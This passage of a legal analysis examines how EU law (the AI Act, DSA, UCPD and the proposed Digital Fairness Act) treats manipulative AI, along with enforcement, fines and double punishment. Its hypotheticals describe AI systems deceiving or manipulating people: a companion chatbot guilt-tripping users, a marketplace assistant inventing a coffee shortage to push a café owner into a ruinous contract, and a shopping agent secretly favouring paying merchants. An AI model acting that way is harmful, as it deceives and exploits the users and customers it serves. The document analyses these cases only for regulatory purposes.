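Under the AI Act, the study is good evidence of a manipulative technique that changes behaviour, but weak evidence of significant harm. It measured how long people stayed and what they thought of the app, and a few more minutes of chatting harms almost no one. An authority would need evidence of more serious harm, for example that repeated guilt-trips make users dependent or isolated.

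A separate prohibition, Article 5(1)(b), protects people whose age, disability, or social or economic circumstances leave them open to exploitation by an AI system. It also requires significant harm. The Forum explains that this prohibition takes precedence when a system targets one of these groups, so it would be the relevant rule for an app aimed at children. Loneliness alone is not on the list, so a lonely adult would have to rely on the general manipulation ban.

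The Forum gives the example of an AI system that manipulates a surgeon into operating in one way rather than another. Of the laws that specifically ban manipulation, only the AI Act applies. The UCPD does not apply because the surgeon is not a consumer and is not making a transactional decision. The DSA ban does not apply because a hospital's software is not an online platform. The AI Act protects the surgeon like anyone else and also counts harm to other people, in this case the patient.

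The DSA ban would apply if the manipulation took place on a platform. Suppose a café owner uses a wholesale marketplace whose AI assistant invents a coffee shortage and pushes the owner into a ruinous three-year contract. The UCPD does not protect the owner, who is acting for business purposes, so the DSA ban still applies. The AI Act's ban may apply too, because losing a livelihood is a significant harm. This is the clearest case of overlap between the two bans, but even here the DSA ban could stop applying if the assistant used the owner's personal data to choose its arguments.

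### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would repeal the UCPD and move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. A new chapter would add specific rules for digital markets, and any breach of them would count as an unfair commercial practice. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) call the name "Digital Fairness Act" a misnomer because the proposal also governs offline trade.

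Parliament and the Council must first agree on a text, which would apply 12 months after it enters into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, mentions a timetable under which the whole act would be binding by 2030.

Article 10 would forbid traders from designing, organising or operating online interfaces in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) notes that the wording closely follows Article 25 DSA but would bind every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover a shop that sells only its own goods from its own website. It would also cover a companion app if the courts treat a chatbot's messages as part of how the trader operates its interface. It would not protect the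 café owner, because it covers only consumers.

The proposal would also lengthen the blacklist of practices banned in all circumstances, adding ten deceptive designs. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists false claims that a product is almost sold out among them. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) mentions fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy advisor at the digital rights network EDRi, welcomes the list. Existing law often prohibits these designs, but authorities have had to prove unfairness through complex assessments, and the designs have kept spreading.

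The Commission could add to or modify this list through delegated acts, binding rules it adopts under powers the legislature gives it. Sibony and colleagues support this power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a constitutional objection, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

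References to the UCPD in other EU laws would become references to the Digital Fairness Act. The DSA's ban on dark patterns would then not apply to practices covered by the Digital Fairness Act. Because Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act is so similar to Article 25 of the DSA, the DSA's ban would cover little more than practices that affect business users or non-economic decisions, whichever reading of "covered by" is correct.

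But Busch and colleagues report that the draft is supposed to give way to laws such as the DSA where they overlap. Taken literally, each ban would give way to the other. The draft could avoid this problem by giving way only where the laws conflict, as the UCPD does. Two nearly identical bans do not conflict, so Article 10 would then apply and the DSA ban would not. The draft is more precise elsewhere. For example, its proposed limits on personalised advertising exempt online platforms already bound by the DSA's advertising rules.

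Domínguez de Olazábal also wants the relationship clarified. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objects to the duplication itself (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). The criticism is fair for Article 10 and the DSA but weaker for the AI Act, whose manipulation ban has a different purpose and a much higher threshold. That ban would still apply alongside consumer law, since Articles 2(9) and 5(8) of the AI Act do not depend on the UCPD.

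Article 17 of the proposal would cover addictive design features, which can encourage compulsive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling and certain interactions with AI. It would mostly require companies to let consumers switch these features off. The proposal also confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which would remove a possible defence for the companion app's provider.

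Domínguez de Olazábal finds the off switch too weak and compares it to cookie banners. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. In its consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Companies may also treat the off switch as a defence. A chatbot could still manipulate someone who had never found the setting, so the law should state that Article 10 applies even when there is an off switch.

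The UCPD specially protects consumers who are vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The proposal would add any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a consumer's judgment. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable would no longer be enough, and argues that ordinary exhaustion or loneliness can change how people respond to commercial pressure. The companion app's lonely users might not meet the gravity requirement. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on such advertising does not contain one.

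The proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate AI agents, meaning software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a briefing by the law firm William Fry, explains that the definition includes AI systems even if a human oversees them. On first use, consumers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain contracts, or none. They could change their choice at any time and would keep their consumer rights even if they let an agent act alone. These rules would not apply to financial services.

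One rule directly addresses a form of manipulation by requiring an agent to disclose its provider's conflicts of interest, such as a merchant's payment for proposing a contract, and to ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer has chosen full autonomy. An agent that quietly favours paying merchants might cost its user a few euros per purchase, far below the AI Act's threshold. Busch, a law professor, therefore has good reason to say that the DSA and the AI Act leave AI shopping agents unregulated. Sibony and colleagues have yet to assess whether the rules on agents would give consumers a high level of protection.

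## Who enforces these rules, and can a company be punished twice?

Each law has its own enforcers, so several authorities can investigate the same manipulative design. More than one can also fine the company for it, but only within limits set by *ne bis in idem*, the right not to be tried or punished twice for the same offence.

### Which authority is responsible?

In most cases, national market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act's manipulation ban. Each member state chooses its own.

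Enforcing the DSA's dark-patterns ban is mainly the job of the digital services coordinator in the country where the platform has its main establishment. The European Commission can also enforce the ban against very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Once the Commission opens proceedings, the national coordinator can no longer act on the same infringement.

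Consumer authorities enforce the UCPD in most countries, but in Germany competitors and consumer associations do most of the enforcement by taking traders to court. Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR.

In July 2026, the EU moved part of the AI Act's supervision to the Commission through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, a very large platform or search engine. It also supervises most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, made the underlying general-purpose model. The change took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT on both grounds, while a national authority normally still supervises a companion app that runs on another company's model.

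The AI Office's exclusive power covers the providers of these systems. It covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Suppose the marketplace with the sofa assistant is a very large platform and buys the assistant from an independent software company. The AI Office supervises the software company, but a national authority supervises the marketplace's use of the assistant. The Commission can also investigate the marketplace under the DSA. If the marketplace built the assistant itself, the AI Office supervises it as both provider and deployer.

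This split fits poorly with the reform's aim of coherent Commission supervision under the two laws. Under a recital, the DSA's risk assessments and audits are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI on very large platforms, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act. The Office must reply within four months and may decline if it gives reasons.

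### How large can the fines be?

The table shows the maximum fine under each law for a marketplace with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, €300 million of it from the countries where it misled consumers.

| | Maximum fine | For this marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act manipulation ban | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €140 million |
| DSA dark-patterns ban | 6% of worldwide turnover | €120 million |
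| UCPD, in coordinated cross-border cases | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | At least €12 million |
| GDPR fairness principle | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €80 million |

National law must allow fines of at least the UCPD figure and may allow larger ones. If turnover figures are unavailable, it must allow fines of at least €2 million. Outside coordinated cases, each country sets its own limit.

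The AI Act's €35 million alternative sets the maximum fine for companies with a turnover below €500 million, because 7% of their turnover is less than €35 million. The exception is small and medium-sized enterprises, which face the lower of the two amounts. The Digital Omnibus extends this concession to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps, but not for breaches of Article 5.

### What can an affected person do?

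Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the AI Act. The AI Office can also act on complaints about the systems it supervises. But the Act gives victims no right to compensation, so they must rely on other law, such as national liability rules.

Under the DSA, users can complain to the coordinator in their own country and claim compensation for losses caused by a platform's breach. The UCPD entitles consumers harmed by unfair practices to remedies that include compensation and, where relevant, a lower price or an end to the contract.

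The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets consumer organisations and other qualified bodies bring collective actions under all these laws, including the GDPR. They can seek an order to stop the practice or redress for affected consumers. The directive protects only consumers, so it would not help the café owner whom a marketplace's assistant pushed into a ruinous contract. The owner could still sue the marketplace for compensation under the DSA.

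Courts can enforce the DSA without waiting for a regulator. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a Dutch case in which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over users' right to a feed not based on profiling. Meta had to change the Facebook and Instagram interfaces in the Netherlands.

### What have authorities done so far?

Authorities could not impose fines for breaking the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI until 2 August 2025, six months after the ban began to apply. The European Union acknowledged in the Omnibus that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

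The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), on X's blue checkmarks, is a more detailed precedent for Article 25 DSA. From 2009, Twitter, as X was then called, gave the badge only to account holders whose identity it had confirmed. The company kept almost the same design when it began selling the badge in November 2022. The Commission calculated that X's reviewers spent no more than 53 to 79 seconds on each application. It also cited a survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed that the badge still required proof of identity.

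X objected that the Commission had issued no guidelines on Article 25 and had too little evidence that users were deceived. The Commission replied that the ban applies without guidelines and that proving an obvious deception does not require consumer testing. On the second point, it drew on the UCPD, whose average-consumer test is not statistical. The Commission accepted that Article 25 should not burden every minor design element of a service, but considered verification central to a platform that presents itself as a source of news.

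X also argued that the Commission had stretched the word "decisions". The Commission replied that because the carve-out in Article 25(2) excludes practices covered by the UCPD, Article 25(1) must protect more than transactional decisions, including decisions about which accounts are authentic. This is a sound reason to apply the ban to non-economic choices, but it does not settle what happens when a practice affects both kinds of decision. For example, a checkmark on a fake company's account may persuade someone to trust its posts and then to buy from it.

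The Commission fined X €120 million, including €45 million for the checkmarks. It called the checkmark breach particularly serious, but treated the novelty of the DSA as a mitigating factor. X's parent companies and Elon Musk are jointly liable for the fine. The Commission applied the 6% limit to the turnover of everything Musk ultimately controls, so a company cannot lower its maximum fine by running a platform through a small subsidiary.

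X.AI Holdings, one of the companies fined, has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. According to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), the company argues that the Commission extended "free and informed decisions" to users' general perception of the service. None of the eight grounds in the published summary mentions the UCPD carve-out, so the Court may clarify what counts as a user's decision without saying when the UCPD covers a practice.

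In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the two other breaches, which concerned its advertising archive and researchers' access to data (European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). The plan did not cover the checkmarks. The December decision gave X 60 working days to announce its measures on the checkmarks and 90 to end that breach.

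In October 2025, the Commission also reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram make illegal content hard to report, through unnecessary steps and potentially deceptive designs (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued preliminary findings that Meta is in noncompliance*). Reporting a post is not a transactional decision, so the UCPD part of the carve-out should not prevent the Commission from applying Article 25's ban on dark patterns. The Commission could also rely on the DSA's rules on reporting tools.

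The X case was comparatively easy to prove, because anyone could see the badge and compare it with the old one. Fabbri suggests that more complex cases, such as those about addictive features in TikTok's feed, may need other investigative tools. The same is probably true of chatbots, which can write a different message to each user.

Authorities have long used data protection and consumer law against dark patterns, often without calling them that. Leiser and Santos (2024), in *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*, examined about 118 regulatory decisions issued up to January 2023. They concluded that these laws deal adequately with visible tricks and with subtler ones, such as hiding the option to withdraw consent, but not with manipulation built into a system's algorithms. Regulators tended to examine the interface and neglect the system behind it. The sample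 was not exhaustive and predates most chatbot cases.

Italian authorities have applied these older laws to chatbots. In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million. Among other breaches of the GDPR, Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age checks. The same authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, separately investigated whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot may produce false information. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to better warnings.

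Neither authority had to prove that a chatbot manipulated anyone. A missing age check or an inadequate warning is much easier to prove than material distortion and significant harm, so authorities have good reason to keep using these laws even where the AI Act's ban might apply.

### When is a second punishment allowed?

Article 50 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits trying or punishing someone again in criminal proceedings for an offence of which they have already been finally acquitted or convicted. An administrative fine can count as criminal if it is meant to punish and is severe enough. Fines under the AI Act and the DSA would very probably qualify.

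The Court of Justice explained the modern test in its 2022 judgment in *bpost* (C-117/20). In 2011, Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million for a discount system it considered discriminatory. In 2012, the competition authority fined bpost about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position through the same system. A court annulled the regulator's fine in 2016, finding no discrimination, and bpost relied on that final judgment to challenge the second fine.

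The Court held that the protection depends on whether the same person faces proceedings over the same facts. It does not matter that the two laws classify those facts differently or protect different interests. An acquittal counts as well as a conviction. But a second set of proceedings may still be justified if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and the following conditions are met:

- clear and precise rules make it possible to predict which conduct may lead to both proceedings;
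- the authorities coordinate, and the proceedings take place close together in time;
- the penalties taken together are proportionate to the seriousness of the offences.

In *Volkswagen Group Italia* (C-27/22), decided in 2023, the Court of Justice applied this test to consumer law. In 2016, Italy's competition authority had fined Volkswagen €5 million under the rules implementing the UCPD, for selling diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests and for advertising them as environmentally friendly. While Volkswagen was still challenging that fine, German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion. Volkswagen paid and waived its right to appeal, so the German decision became final before the Italian one.

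The Court held that *ne bis in idem* could prevent Italy from upholding its fine, even though Italy had acted earlier, because the principle depends on which decision becomes final first. The facts had to be identical, not just similar, and the Court left the Italian judges to decide whether they were. A second punishment could still have been justified, but the German and Italian authorities did not appear to have coordinated their proceedings.

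### Applying the test to manipulative AI

In the café case, both the AI Act and the DSA may apply to the assistant's invented coffee shortage. If the Commission fines the marketplace under the DSA and the fine becomes final, a fine under the AI Act for the same conversations would probably punish the marketplace a second time for the same facts, even though the AI Act also requires significant harm.

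Fining a company under both laws could still be lawful. The AI Act addresses serious harm from AI, while the DSA protects free choice on platforms, so the two fines would serve different aims. A company can also foresee both fines, because Article 5(8) of the AI Act expressly preserves other prohibitions. Whether both fines are lawful would therefore depend mainly on coordination, timing and the total amount. In theory, the example marketplace could face fines of up to €260 million, or 13% of its turnover, but that total would be hard to justify unless the harm was exceptionally serious.

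The law already provides for some coordination. Article 99(7) of the AI Act requires authorities setting a fine to consider fines already imposed under other laws for the same conduct, and the Digital Omnibus applies this rule to the AI Office. Under the Omnibus's recitals, AI Act and DSA authorities should also exchange views regularly and respect *ne bis in idem*. But they may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If it refuses, two parts of the Commission could have to collect the same evidence separately, which would make the coordination required by *bpost* harder.

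The DSA and the UCPD should rarely lead to two fines for the same practice, because the carve-out usually means that only the UCPD applies. Two fines are more likely under the AI Act and the UCPD, since both apply in full and often have different enforcers. If an AI system pushes consumers into harmful loans, a consumer authority in one country and an AI authority in another might both investigate. Under *Volkswagen*, a modest consumer-law fine could then block a much larger one under the AI Act if the authorities have not coordinated, which gives the company an incentive to accept the smaller fine quickly.

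The protection against double punishment does not prevent an authority from ordering a company to change its interface, or consumers from claiming compensation. It does not stop authorities from fining both the supplier of an AI assistant and the independent marketplace that uses it, because they are different companies. It also does not cover separate conduct, which is why the Commission could fine X for three breaches in one decision.

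The Guidelines offer little help with these questions. Paragraph 56 mentions *ne bis in idem* only for conduct that breaches several provisions of the AI Act, such as an unlabelled deepfake that is also a deceptive technique. It does not address parallel proceedings under the DSA or the UCPD.

### Would the Digital Fairness Act reduce the overlap?

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission enforce consumer law itself. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this is the more important reason for replacing the UCPD with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only rules that apply directly. Article 30(4) would give the Commission power over "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the current rules on cooperation between consumer authorities, these are practices that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, which together have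 at least two-thirds of the EU's population.

Article 35(6) would allow the Commission to fine a trader up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. For national fines in coordinated cases, countries would still have to set the maximum at no less than 4% of the trader's turnover in the countries concerned, or €2 million if turnover data are unavailable. The example marketplace's maximum fine under consumer law could therefore rise from €12 million, in a country that sets the lowest permitted maximum, to €120 million.

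Central enforcement should reduce the number of parallel consumer cases in different countries, and with it the risk of another *Volkswagen*. But it would increase a company's potential fines when consumer law and the AI Act both apply. The Commission could then pursue a company under both laws over the same AI assistant on a very large marketplace, with fines of up to 6% of turnover under consumer law and 7% under the AI Act.

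A single institution can coordinate its own cases more easily than a German prosecutor and an Italian consumer authority can coordinate theirs. However, the regular exchanges requested in the Omnibus cover only the authorities that enforce the AI Act and the DSA. The legislature should extend these exchanges to consumer enforcement and make them mandatory, so that companies know in advance how the Commission will divide such cases.
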